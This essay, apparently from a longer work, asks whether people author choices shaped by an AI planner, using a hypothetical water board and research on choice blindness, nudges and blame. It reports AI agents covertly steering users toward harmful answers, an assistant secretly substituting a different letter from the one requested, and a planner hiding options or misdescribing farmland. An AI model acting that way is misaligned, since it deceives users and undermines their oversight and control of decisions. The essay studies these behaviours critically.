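Budgets lie on a single scale, but plans of different kinds may not, and this can give even more power to whoever arranges the votes. Suppose three members rank the water plans as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasurer | Dam | Desalination | Pipeline |
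| Member from the valley | Desalination | Pipeline | Dam |
| Member from the drought-hit town | Pipeline | Dam | Desalination |

If the board votes on two plans at a time, the dam beats desalination by two to one, desalination beats the pipeline by two to one, and the pipeline beats the dam by two to one. Each member has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Now suppose the planner has the board vote on two of the plans, then puts the winner against the remaining one:

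| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam or desalination | Dam | Dam or pipeline | Pipeline |
| Desalination or pipeline | Desalination | Desalination or dam | Dam |
| Pipeline or dam | Pipeline | Pipeline or desalination | Desalination |

The plan that the planner holds back until the final vote always wins. The planner can therefore choose the result by choosing the voting order, without removing any plans or changing their descriptions.

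This assumes that members vote sincerely, for whichever of the two plans in front of them they prefer. According to *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, many theorists have argued that an agenda setter has near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters but much less over strategic ones, who look ahead. Looking ahead would change the water board's result. If the first vote is between the dam and desalination, the treasurer can see that the dam would go on to lose to the pipeline, which he likes least, so he votes for desalination, his second choice, and it wins. But if the planner expects members to look ahead, it can still get the pipeline chosen by holding back the dam until the second vote instead. The article adds that the theorists considered only one type of agenda, and that common parliamentary practice allows a wider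 range, which gives agenda setters more influence, even over strategic voters.

Riker thought someone in the planner's position might do nothing wrong. He discussed the chair of an aviation club who arranged its votes on which planes to lease so that his own preference would win. Riker argued that when different procedures produce different winners, the group has no single preference for the chair to override, and the chair has no neutral order to use instead. Noggle finds this less convincing when Riker applies it to electoral districts. Every map isn't equally legitimate just because there may be no uniquely correct one.

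If Riker is right, the planner hasn't defied the board's will, because the board has no settled will on the matter. But that doesn't make it the planner's job to decide. The members could hold all three votes, notice the cycle and choose how to break it, perhaps by debating further or picking the cheapest plan. If the planner quietly fixes the order, they may falsely believe that a majority prefers the winner to both of the other plans.

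Disclosing the order of votes might not be enough. Noggle discusses Andrew Sabl's work on "heresthetic overload", in which political actors release a huge amount of information and then offer a biased way to make sense of it. Sabl thinks this works especially well with procedures because they are so complicated and obscure. For example, a planner could explain the order of votes in a 90-page annex, which no member would read in full.

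### How much choice does authorship require?

The board approved a budget of 79 because it had good reasons to prefer 79 to 20, and to that extent the choice was its own. But it never had the chance to choose between 79 and 50. If a resident asks why the board is spending so much, its reasons explain only why it didn't choose 20.

Noggle makes a related distinction between manipulating a person's mind and closing off her options. Manipulation undermines her autonomy while she is deciding what she wants. Closing off options doesn't interfere with how she decides, but it limits her ability to get what she would have chosen.

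In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options, as well as the mental abilities to choose and independence from coercion and manipulation. He imagines a man trapped for life in a pit, with enough food to survive. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear. Nobody interferes with his reasoning and he has plenty of choices, but they are all trivial. Raz thinks adequacy depends more on variety than on number, so someone choosing among hundreds of identical houses has no real choice.

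Raz's condition would count against a menu of three nearly identical dams. It is less useful for criticizing a menu that offers a dam, a desalination plant and a pipeline but leaves out leak repair, because those three options are quite different and Raz doesn't think autonomy depends on having any particular option. That menu could pass his test even though it omits the plan the committee's members would have liked best. Raz was also describing what a person needs over a whole life, which doesn't translate easily to one decision by a committee.

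Ji argues that having many options may not be enough for big decisions. Adapting work by the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, Ji distinguishes selecting an option from opting, which means taking up a future as one's own. To opt, people must understand that they are opening one future and closing off others, and they must be able to contest the terms on which the choice appears and to refuse it. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with converting, in which coercion moves someone into a new outlook, and drifting, in which someone enters a future through inertia or the momentum of a procedure. The distinction concerns how people enter a future, so a life someone drifted into may still turn out well.

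Ji uses "illusion of opting" for cases where an AI system preserves the outward signs of a meaningful choice but weakens people's ability to make one. One example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, while AI is also transforming the entry-level jobs the student hopes to get. A system can estimate the student's chances of employment, but it can't determine what a career in the field will mean to the student, whose values may change over the course of it.

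A water board could drift in the same way. If the planner first asks it to approve a survey, then an access road and then the purchase of some farms, the members may be committed to the dam before they have discussed whether to flood the valley. An outsider might not notice, since people who drift can look just like people who opt. Opting is too demanding a standard for the maintenance budget. Ji intends it for decisions that are transformative and hard to reverse.

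Some of Ji's proposals would be useful even to a board that rejects the philosophy behind them. Ji recommends keeping alternatives visible until people make an irreversible commitment, and keeping lasting records of the assumptions behind a recommendation. The water board could ask the planner to keep its rejected plans on file. It could also vote on flooding the valley before anyone builds the road.

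### Can delegating the search be a choice of one's own?

Nobody chooses from every possibility. A couple who hire an architect see only a few of the houses that could be built on their land, but they don't usually feel that the architect has taken the decision away from them. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets always influence people's aspirations, and worries more about AI turning these loose influences into a single closed, accelerated path. Romer and Rosenthal also see advantages in agenda control. In their bridge example, open competition between proposals often produces no stable winner, whereas a single agenda setter always produces a decision, and with little effort.

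People can still author a choice when they delegate the search for options. If the members tell the planner to discard any plan that costs over 10% more than the cheapest, the exclusions reflect their priorities, even though they never see those plans. But they gave no such instruction about leak repair, which the planner dropped because of a rule against plans with many small works. The members couldn't have endorsed that rule because they didn't know about it.

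It is more reasonable to require that the board know about any rule that removed a strong plan, and be able to change the rule and have the planner search again, than to require it to approve every rule in advance. A planner may use thousands of rules, and most won't affect anything the members care about. Leak repair cost only 3% more than the dam, so the planner would have had to tell the board that a rule had removed it. The members might well have agreed that many small works are too hard to manage, but then they would have rejected leak repair themselves.

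Delegation is also riskier if the board has no other source of proposals. Romer and Rosenthal compare the agenda setter to a monopolist protected by "barriers to entry" and point out that the people who lose from this arrangement have an incentive to end it. If the treasurer or a residents' group could add a budget to the menu, the planner couldn't expect to win with 79, because somebody would propose 50.

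### The 2009 review of Afghanistan policy

Presidents also depend on other people to find their options. In the autumn of 2009, Barack Obama was deciding whether to send more American troops to Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, had warned that the mission would probably fail without more resources and a new strategy. Hoffman and Crowther report in a National Defense University study that he submitted three force levels: 40,000 more troops, which he preferred; 85,000; or 8,500 to train and advise Afghan forces, with no extra combat power. (Military Strategy Magazine gives the smallest figure as 10,000.) Some people on the National Security Council derided this as a "Goldilocks" approach, with two throwaway options around the one the military wanted. Obama had asked for strategies that differed in method as well as troop numbers.

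Obama had four options by the time of a meeting on 11 November. According to Woodward, in *Obama's Wars* (2010), he dismissed the 85,000-troop option and a "hybrid" of 20,000 as unrealistic. That left the 40,000-troop option and a plan from Defense Secretary Robert Gates for 30,000 to 35,000, which postponed a decision on the last brigade for a year. Obama thought these two were really the same plan. "You have essentially given me one option," he told his advisers. Admiral Michael Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, answered that they had tried to present a range but believed McChrystal's option was the best. Mullen later said he hadn't seen any other path.

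If Mullen was sincere, the menu was narrow because the advisers were convinced, and they may not have meant to trick anyone. An AI planner could produce a similar menu by listing its top-ranked plan alongside others it scores far lower. The forecast of failure may also have worked like a bad fallback in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If refusing the troops meant losing the war within a year, sending 40,000 would look better than it would if the status quo were tolerable.

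Obama also heard different ideas from people outside the military command. Vice President Joe Biden, with help from the council's staff, argued for a narrower campaign against al Qaeda that needed no extra troops. The ambassador to Afghanistan, Karl Eikenberry, and the regional envoy, Richard Holbrooke, thought the real problem was Pakistan. Obama chaired nine meetings totaling about 25 hours. Woodward writes that Gates agreed they owed the president another option, that it never came, and that Obama eventually acknowledged he had to help design one himself. *Woodward describes Obama's incoherent "terms sheet"* (2010), a Small Wars Journal post based on newspaper accounts of the book, says that Obama dictated detailed specifications for the strategy in a six-page document. In December he ordered 30,000 more troops and set July 2011 as the date to begin withdrawing.

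Commentators disagree about how far the decision was Obama's own. *Obama Drove Afghan Strategy Debate*, on the blog Outside the Beltway, describes newspaper reports from the time that showed him taking control of the process. A 2010 *Book review* in Small Wars Journal argues that he gave in because he lacked the stature to stand up to his military advisers or replace them. It quotes CIA director Leon Panetta's view that no Democratic president can go against military advice he has asked for. Marsh (2014), in *Obama's Surge*, calls the decision a political compromise that reflected the advisers' positions in government. The evidence is also limited. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly notes that Woodward's book relies on interviews with senior officials and documents from various sources, and isn't a comprehensive account.

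Obama's final number fell within the range Gates had proposed, so he didn't depart entirely from his advisers' options. His influence is clearer in the timetable. The chart he saw in November showed troops arriving over 15 months and the total taking six years to return to the existing level of 68,000. He insisted that the troops arrive and begin to leave sooner.

Obama could tell that his options were narrow because they differed mainly in troop numbers, and because Biden and others were arguing for something else. The water board has no such clues, since its three plans look varied and no one on the board has heard of the leak repair plan. To be in Obama's position, the board would need someone other than the planner to look for alternatives.

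## Does feeling that a choice is one's own show that it is?

Unlike President Obama, the water board's members have no complaint about their options. If a reporter asked whether the dam was their decision, they would say yes and give their reasons. That answer deserves some weight because, in several theories of autonomy, including Frankfurt's and Christman's, a person's attitude to her choice is part of what makes it hers. But people can be wrong about why they chose something, and an influence that shaped a choice may also have shaped how the chooser feels about it.

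### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein write that they want to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". The phrase is about welfare, and people can be pleased with a result they didn't choose. A supplier of AI planners could still turn the phrase into a test of authorship, arguing that if the members are happy with the dam and with how they came to choose it, the choice was theirs.

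*Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives examples where the standard works well. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medicine, so his doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and graphic pictures on cigarette packets make him quit. Both men wanted the result beforehand and welcome it afterwards. Jonathan is a harder case. He liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone does it. The standard doesn't specify whether to use his judgment from before or after the warnings.

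In the hardest cases, people have no earlier preference to consult. Mary, for example, would like whichever health plan was her default, the cheap Bronze plan or the expensive Gold one, and wouldn't want to switch. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor recommended it and stressed what he could lose by refusing, he would agree and think he was better off. If the doctor advised against it and stressed what he could lose by going ahead, he would decline and also think he was better off.

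If the board resembles Thomas, we can't infer from its satisfaction with the dam who chose it, because the members would have been just as satisfied with any plan the planner promoted. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't be used to choose between the two worlds in such cases. He would look directly at people's welfare, or find out what informed people select when they have to choose for themselves. But he thinks the standard still rules out some nudges. Gretchen used to enjoy high-calorie lunches, and now enjoys salad because her employer has moved it to the front of the cafeteria. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would not have met the standard. Sunstein admits that this may not be entirely comforting, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero finds that he loves Big Brother.

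The economist Robert Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, doubts that the later judgement is as settled as Sunstein assumes. He imagines that Thomas has agreed to the operation and, shortly before it starts, looks at a medical website that stresses the risks. Thomas may now wish he had refused. His judgement about what is good for him depends on which description he has just read, so we can't use it to decide which description he ought to read.

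### Before, after or fully informed?

One way around this problem is to ask people about an influence before it affects them. Most of the members had no view on dams when they opened the menu, but they could have had views about how they wanted the planner to treat them. If they had asked it to put farmland first, a vote affected by that order would still be their own.

What people ask for in advance is also better evidence than what they say they would welcome. In an online survey by Sunstein, 70% of about 200 people said they had some issue with self-control, large or small. He takes this as a sign that many people would welcome some help. Sugden objects that the question sets a low bar, and that its opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use tools that restrain them. For example, a British betting firm with 2.7 million online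 customers offered a button that locked gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. Customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, which is only about one in 900, but those gamblers clearly asked for the restraint.

Advance requests cover only the influences that people foresee. For the rest, someone could actually carry out the hypothetical disclosure test by telling the members after the vote how the planner made the menu and asking whether they still stand by their decision. This informed endorsement should count for more than the answer they gave the reporter. But whoever informs them has to choose an order and emphasis for the facts, so Thomas's problem can return. The endorsement is most convincing if it stays the same under different descriptions, as with a patient who hears both survival and mortality figures.

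Some economists would instead work out what people would prefer if they knew everything relevant and made no mistakes. Sugden calls these "latent" preferences and thinks the idea has no basis in psychology, because it assumes that errors hide a rational agent with stable preferences inside each person. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* makes a similar objection to the "purified" preferences in *Nudge*, because behavioural economists have found that people construct their preferences when they face a choice.

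Even if we could calculate such preferences, they would be poor evidence of authorship, because they can show that a plan suits someone but not that she chose it. A planner might prove that a perfectly informed board would have picked the dam, but it could prove the same thing if the board had never met.

### People who defend choices they never made

A series of experiments suggests that people can sincerely endorse something they have just rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Three times in each session, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

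Of 354 swaps, participants noticed only 46, or 13%, at the time. Even counting the cases where they said later that they had noticed something, the total was no more than 26%. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

The participants' explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional for the swapped photographs as for the ones they had chosen. Some explanations cited features that only the swapped photograph had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Others cited features that only the original had, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had liked her smile. So some participants still had access to their original reasons, even though they hadn't noticed the swap.

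People might care too little about strangers' faces for this to matter, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the same thing with moral and political opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles, and the others rated statements on current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden strip of glue had pulled away a slip of paper and reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should not monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should.

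Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and nearly half of the reversed controversies, usually assuming they had misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. The researchers also gave transcripts of the discussions to three raters who didn't know the original answers. The raters unanimously judged 53% of participants to have argued for the opposite of their own view at least once.

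The more strongly participants agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to notice its reversal, although they missed nearly a third of reversals even when their original answer was a 1 or a 9. Politically active people were better at noticing reversals on current controversies than on general principles. But people who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else. Someone's confidence in her convictions may therefore be a worse guide to whether she would notice a reversal than how closely she has followed the issue.

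*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found an even higher rate of choice blindness. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers, which is how developers often collect the preferences they use to train language models. Later, a page showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to give their reasons. Participants missed 91% of 200 swaps. Nine people reported none of the swaps at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards, so people who say nothing may still have noticed. The study is small, and many of the original preferences were probably weak.

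These experiments give reason to doubt that a sincere and detailed explanation gives a person's real reasons. A member who explains why she chose the dam may be describing what seems good about it now, not remembering what moved her at the time. The swap can also change what people want. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that, in earlier studies, people liked a rejected option more after accepting it as their own choice. If so, the swap helped to produce the later approval, which makes it an experimental example of Sugden's difficulty.

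The original choices may still have been the participants' own. The experimenters intervened only after people had chosen, so their results show how people remember and explain choices but don't show how they made them. The participants may also have had real opinions. Hall and colleagues point out that otherwise half the Swedish population would have no articulated view on the most visible moral issues of the day. They suggest that some of the participants' flexibility may be a healthy openness to other views. Participants also had little reason to suspect a trick, because photographs and questionnaires don't normally change by themselves.

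The "forcing" that stage magicians use is closer to what a planner does when it writes a menu, because the influence comes before the choice. As *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* describes it, a magician gets a spectator to take a particular option, and the spectator still reports having chosen freely among all of them.

### When an AI does the steering

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice when an AI adviser is working against them. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about either shopping or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had four possible answers, one good and three harmful. Participants rated the answers, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One agent tried to help. Another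 had the secret goal of steering the participant to one particular harmful answer, which was worth 100 points, while the good answer was worth none. A third had the same goal and a list of manipulative tactics.

In the emotional problems, participants switched to a harmful answer in about 42% of cases with either manipulative agent, compared with 13% with the helpful one. In the shopping problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative agents and either 28% or 36% with the helpful one (the paper's results and abstract differ). The tactics didn't increase the number of harmful choices, so the secret goal was apparently enough to produce the effect.

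Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. In the shopping problems, 87% found the agent with only a secret goal helpful, compared with 79% for the agent that also had tactics and 98% for the helpful agent. Without prompting, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in the agent with only a secret goal, and 29% did so for the agent with tactics. The tactics may have made participants more suspicious of the agent without making it more effective. In the emotional problems, fewer than 10% mentioned any suspicion.

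Actual suspicion could be higher, because the researchers didn't ask about it directly. They also didn't ask whether participants felt the decisions were their own, and calling an adviser helpful doesn't show that they did. Participants chose among unbranded, invented products for an imaginary customer, and probably cared less than they would have if they were spending their own money. The agents used GPT-4o, an older model, so the exact percentages may not hold for current systems.

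In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people whether an AI's words expressed their views. They had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues. An AI model produced a version of each paragraph from the writer's rating of the issue, their notes or their full text, and the writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. They changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better.

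Readers who didn't know which paragraphs came from an AI saw the writers as about 4 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, 8 points more confident, and considerably more educated when the writers had AI help. When the researchers asked the writers about such changes in general, most didn't want AI to make their politics seem more extreme.

The writers may have been right to call the AI version closer to their views. Readers found the AI versions clearer and much more informative, so those versions may have stated the writers' reasons better while misrepresenting how strongly they held their views. A feeling of ownership can be right about one aspect of a text and wrong about another. A board member might rightly recognize her concern about drought in the planner's description of the dam, but overlook that the description sounds far more certain than she is.

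In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) examined what happens when an assistant changes the decision itself. In his experiment, 360 Americans managed an imaginary investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. When the startup's main investor pulled out, the participants decided to withdraw completely and asked the assistant to write a cancellation letter. It wrote that letter for one group, but for another it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. In four other groups, it openly questioned the decision or asked whether the participant wanted to hear its view.

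| What the assistant did | Sent a letter | Sent a cancellation letter | Rated the assistant as trying to change their mind (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 88.3% | 2.57 |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 86.7% | 11.7% | 2.37 |
| Questioned the decision or offered its view (four groups) | 46.8–60.7% | 46.8–60.7% | 3.90–4.60 |

Of the 60 people who received the substituted letter, 45 sent it. As a group, the 60 saw no more sign of persuasion than people whose assistant had obeyed. When Yang asked the 45 afterwards what they wanted, 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment and 11 said they still wanted to cancel it.

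Many of the 34 would probably have changed their minds without the substituted letter, since 43% of the people who received the correct letter also ended up preferring suspension. Yang asked participants about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so we can't tell who missed the substitution and who noticed it and approved. Participants also couldn't edit the letter, and the assistant's replies came from a script. The 11 are the clearest evidence, because they sent a letter that contradicted what they said they wanted.

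### What does a high acceptance rate mean?

Many AI agents ask for permission before doing something risky, such as deleting files, and developers can count how often users agree. If users accept 95% of requests, a developer might claim that users are supervising the agent and are happy with what it does.

The figure fits very different users. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 950 are sound and 50 are not. A careful user accepts all the sound ones and refuses the others, for an acceptance rate of 95%. A careless user refuses one request in 20 at random, and also has an acceptance rate of 95%. The careful user lets through none of the 50 bad requests, while the careless one lets through about 47. In general, if *g* is the share of requests that are sound, and the user accepts a share *a* of the sound requests and a share *b* of the unsound ones, then:

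acceptance rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

When nearly all requests are sound, *b* hardly affects the total, even though *b* measures whether anyone is paying attention. A user who accepts everything scores 100%, only five points more than a careful user.

Someone who has checked an agent's requests for six months and found no mistakes may reasonably stop reading them closely. Her approvals then look the same as those of someone who never read any requests, but she has a reason to rely on the agent. Even so, her approval of a particular request is weak evidence that she wanted that action.

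To tell these users apart, a developer would need to know how they respond to requests they ought to refuse. With users' agreement, it could occasionally insert a harmless request that contradicts their instructions and measure how many accept it. Yang's substituted letter was a similar test. Participants sent a letter 88.3% of the time when it followed their instructions and 86.7% of the time when it didn't, so the two assistants would seem equally faithful to anyone who saw only those rates.

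Developers also have a reason not to rely on acceptance as a goal. Röttger and colleagues trained models to score candidate paragraphs and used them to select versions that distorted writers' views less, but writers accepted these versions less often. A supplier that rewarded its planner for acceptance might therefore discourage it from representing the board accurately.

### Does it help to tell people?

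If people feel that a choice is their own only because they don't know what influenced it, telling them about the influence ought to change how they choose or how they feel about the choice. In a second experiment, Röttger and colleagues gave some of 669 new writers a warning that they had to acknowledge before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the versions. Depending on the group, the warning mentioned changes that earlier writers had disliked (such as making political opinions seem more extreme), changes they had welcomed, or both.

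Writers who saw no warning edited 23% of the AI's paragraphs and preferred 58% of them to their own, and none of the warnings detectably changed either figure. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain why writers accept AI text. Perhaps the writers knew about the distortion and thought the clearer prose was worth it.

However, the warnings described only what AI tends to do. A writer couldn't tell from them whether her own paragraph now seemed more extreme, or which sentence was responsible. A notice that "descriptions can affect decisions" would be similarly useless to the water board. It would help the members much more to know that the planner had replaced "flooded farmland" with "a new lake" because boards approve more dams when they read that wording. The experiment doesn't show how people respond to such specific disclosure, or whether it would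 change their sense of autonomy.

Yang's results suggest that people can notice an influence and still respond to it. In one group, the assistant openly questioned the withdrawal and reminded participants of the main reason they had given for investing. These participants could tell that it was trying to persuade them, yet 65% ended up preferring suspension, compared with 43% of those whose assistant simply obeyed.

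This needn't have made the decision any less theirs, because reminding people of their own reasons can be an ordinary form of argument. So whether an influence still works after it is disclosed is a poor test of authorship. The members might keep voting for the dam because they have considered the planner's emphasis on drought and agree with it, or because they can't stop picturing dry taps. To find out which, someone would have to ask whether they want that picture to influence their vote.

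An assistant can also ask permission before it tries to influence someone. When one did so in Yang's experiment, 37 of 61 participants chose to hear its view. Of those who listened, 68% ended up favouring suspension, compared with 42% of those who didn't. The difference may partly reflect who chose to listen, since people with doubts had more reason to. But those who listened had invited the influence, which gives them a better claim to call the result their own than people who received an altered letter without knowing it had been altered.

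### What a sense of ownership can tell us

The board members' statement that the dam was their decision is good evidence that they accept it now and are prepared to defend it. Their acceptance matters because the project will take years, and a board that already regrets its vote may not finish it. The statement is weaker evidence of what caused the vote, and weaker still of what they would have chosen from a different set of options.

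A feeling of ownership is stronger evidence when the person would probably have lacked it if the choice were not hers. A member has passed several tests she could have failed if she ranked a dam first in writing before she saw the menu, still prefers it after reading the case for desalination, and knows which plans the planner dropped. Knowing the subject well also helps. But a change of mind doesn't prove that a choice isn't one's own. Jonathan, for example, changed his view about phones and driving because the warnings showed him a real danger.

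Feeling that a choice was *not* one's own is often more informative than feeling that it was. A planner that seeks approval has good reason to keep the members content, so it is less likely to have caused their discontent. If a member learns how the menu was made and says she would never have voted for the dam, the supplier can't easily attribute her objection to the planner's framing. Someone else's framing might still have influenced her, since the farmers can also choose their words carefully.

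Klenk and Hancock call for research on the experiences that lead people to feel that online technology has compromised their autonomy. Such research could identify influences that people resent, but would tend to miss those they enjoy or never notice. The members never noticed the omission of leak repair. They would feel the same about the dam whether the planner had dropped leak repair for a good reason or a bad one, however honestly they examined their feelings.

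## Is the person who approves responsible for the result?

The dam goes ahead, and its reservoir floods 40 farms. The farmers will want to know who is responsible, and they may not care whether the board members feel the choice was their own.

"Responsible" can mean at least three things. An outcome is attributable to people if we can trace it to something they did, and this flood traces to the members' vote. People are answerable for an outcome if others can properly demand their reasons. They are accountable for it if others may blame or penalize them.

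People can be responsible in one of these senses and not in another. If the members had surveyed the site carefully and a landslide no geologist could have predicted then broke the dam, the disaster would still trace to their vote. Residents could ask the members why they built there, but the answer would be good enough that nobody should blame them. The board might still have to pay compensation, perhaps years later, after every member who voted for the dam had left office.

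### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually hold that someone can be praised or blamed for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing.

In the entry's main example, John presses a button on a gym wall. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. Whether we can blame him seems to depend on whether he was aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might happen as a result, and what he could have done instead. If he thought the button was a light switch, he isn't directly to blame.

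Philosophers disagree about the fourth kind of awareness. Neil Levy holds that we can blame people only if they believed they had alternatives and understood why those alternatives mattered. Carolina Sartorio thinks someone can be to blame even if she knew she couldn't have done otherwise, as long as that knowledge didn't interfere with her deliberation.

The water board's responsibility depends on which options the AI lists and how it describes them. A fair list would include leak repair as well as the dam, and would describe the farms that the reservoir would flood. The members could then choose either plan, knowing what each involved. If they chose the dam, and it is wrong to flood 40 farms to save 3% of the cost, they would be to blame, even though an AI found and described the plans.

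A pruned menu describes the farms accurately but leaves out leak repair. The members know what they are doing to the farmers and know that they could build a desalination plant instead, so they meet even Levy's requirement. But the farmers can directly blame them only for preferring the dam to the plans they knew about. That complaint may be weak if desalination would have cost twice as much. The stronger complaint is that the board could have mended its pipes for 3% more, which the members didn't know.

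A deceptive menu describes the valley as uninhabited scrubland. Nobody forces the members to approve the dam, but they don't know they are flooding farms, just as John didn't know he was starting a treadmill. They might still deserve some blame if they knew that large reservoirs usually displace somebody. Some philosophers think people are to blame only if they foresaw the specific kind of harm they caused, while others think it is enough to have foreseen that someone might be harmed.

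### Should the members have asked for more?

Most philosophers think that ignorance does not fully excuse a person who is to blame for being ignorant. Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for something a person does, or fails to do, that leaves her unaware that her later conduct is wrong. For example, John might have thrown away the gym's operating booklet or ignored a warning sign above the button. The members' benighting act was failing to ask what the planner had left out. They knew they were looking at only three of the 400 plans that had met the requirements. If they had asked which rejected plans cost nearly as little as the dam, they might have learned about leak repair.

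Michael Zimmerman and others hold that someone is to blame for staying ignorant only if she was aware at the time that she was doing wrong, or if she was unaware because of an earlier wrong that she knowingly committed. On this view, a chair who thought "we really ought to ask about the other plans" and let it go because it was late would be to blame, but a member who never thought of the question probably would not. This would excuse much of what people ordinarily blame one another for, because careless people often don't notice that they are being careless.

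Opponents give the example of a babysitter who forgets that an infant has a food allergy and feeds it the wrong thing. She seems blameworthy, although the allergy wasn't on her mind. They add that if only conscious thoughts counted, people could avoid blame by never considering whether they were acting wrongly. This reply is especially convincing in the board's case, because a large part of its members' job is to think of questions about proposals.

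Even if the members were careless not to ask about rejected plans, they may not be to blame for the farmers losing their land in the flood. Asking would have changed nothing if the planner kept no record of those plans, or would have replied that none was nearly as good.

Other people may also have discouraged them from asking. *Socializing Responsibility*, a chapter in *Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility*, argues that institutions may be responsible when individuals fail to meet the knowledge condition. People can form their beliefs virtuously and still be wrong because of how their society distributes the signs of who is reliable. If a ministry had certified that the planner always showed every competitive plan, the members would have had less reason to check, and the ministry would bear more responsibility.

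### Does manipulation reduce blame?

Philosophers have written a great deal about manipulation and responsibility, but mostly about extreme cases in which someone reprograms a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few have asked whether ordinary manipulation has a similar effect on a smaller scale.

Todd's encyclopedia article *Manipulation* (2013) describes a typical extreme case. Neuroscientists put a chip in Jones's brain that makes him want to rob a store and want to have that desire. By Frankfurt's standard, Jones is responsible for the robbery because he acts on a desire he endorses, but that conclusion seems wrong. Philosophers who think people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do can reply to such cases in two ways. They can take a "soft line" and identify a condition of responsibility that the manipulated person fails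 to meet, or a "hard line" and accept that he is responsible anyway.

A menu leaves most of a board member's mind unchanged, so we can look for the particular condition for responsibility that the manipulation affected. In *Epistemic Conditions for Moral Responsibility and Information Manipulation*, Long holds that people can be responsible for what they do based on manipulated information, even if they would not have done it without that information.

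People who were manipulated into a choice can plausibly still be blamed for it in some cases. Suppose the planner doubles its estimate of the construction jobs the dam would create. One member knows that the reservoir will flood 40 farms and that their owners will get almost no compensation, but she votes for the dam because of the jobs. She would have voted against it if she had seen the true estimate. The farmers can still blame her if even the false number of jobs wouldn't have justified treating them so badly, because she knew what she was doing to them. She would have a much better excuse if the planner had hidden the farms instead. Her responsibility depends mainly on whether the manipulation concealed what made the vote wrong, which it could do even without changing anyone's vote.

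Fear raises a different problem because it can interfere with a person's control even when nothing is hidden from them. The member from the drought-hit town may know all about the farms but be too frightened to give them proper weight. People usually make some allowance for a decision made in panic, but they would make less for her if she had a month to calm down and consult her colleagues.

People can also be expected to guard against some tactics. Todd says that someone swayed by a date's cologne can't complain of manipulation, because she should have expected such tactics on a date and taken precautions. Similarly, if the members knew that the planner's supplier earned a fee for every approved dam, they should have had someone else check the description.

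It may also matter whether anyone intended to mislead the members. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) raises several challenges to theories on which being subject to another agent's will significantly affects a person's responsibility. On such a theory, a supplier who deliberately called the farms scrubland might reduce the members' responsibility more than an accidental error would. Under the knowledge condition, the members have the same excuse in both cases, since they know equally little about the valley. That seems the better result when the farmers are judging the members, though the supplier's intentions matter more when the farmers ask who else is to blame.

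### Can two people both be fully to blame?

Suppose the supplier's sales director has the planner describe the valley as scrubland because he expects the board to refuse to flood farms. The board's chair has visited the valley and knows the description is false. She wants the dam, so she says nothing, and her colleagues approve it in good faith. She could have stopped the vote by telling them about the farms.

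If the false description had been a clerical error, the chair would still be to blame for letting her colleagues flood 40 farms. If the director had fooled the chair too, he would still be to blame for getting the board to approve the flooding. One's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the other's blame, so both could be fully to blame.

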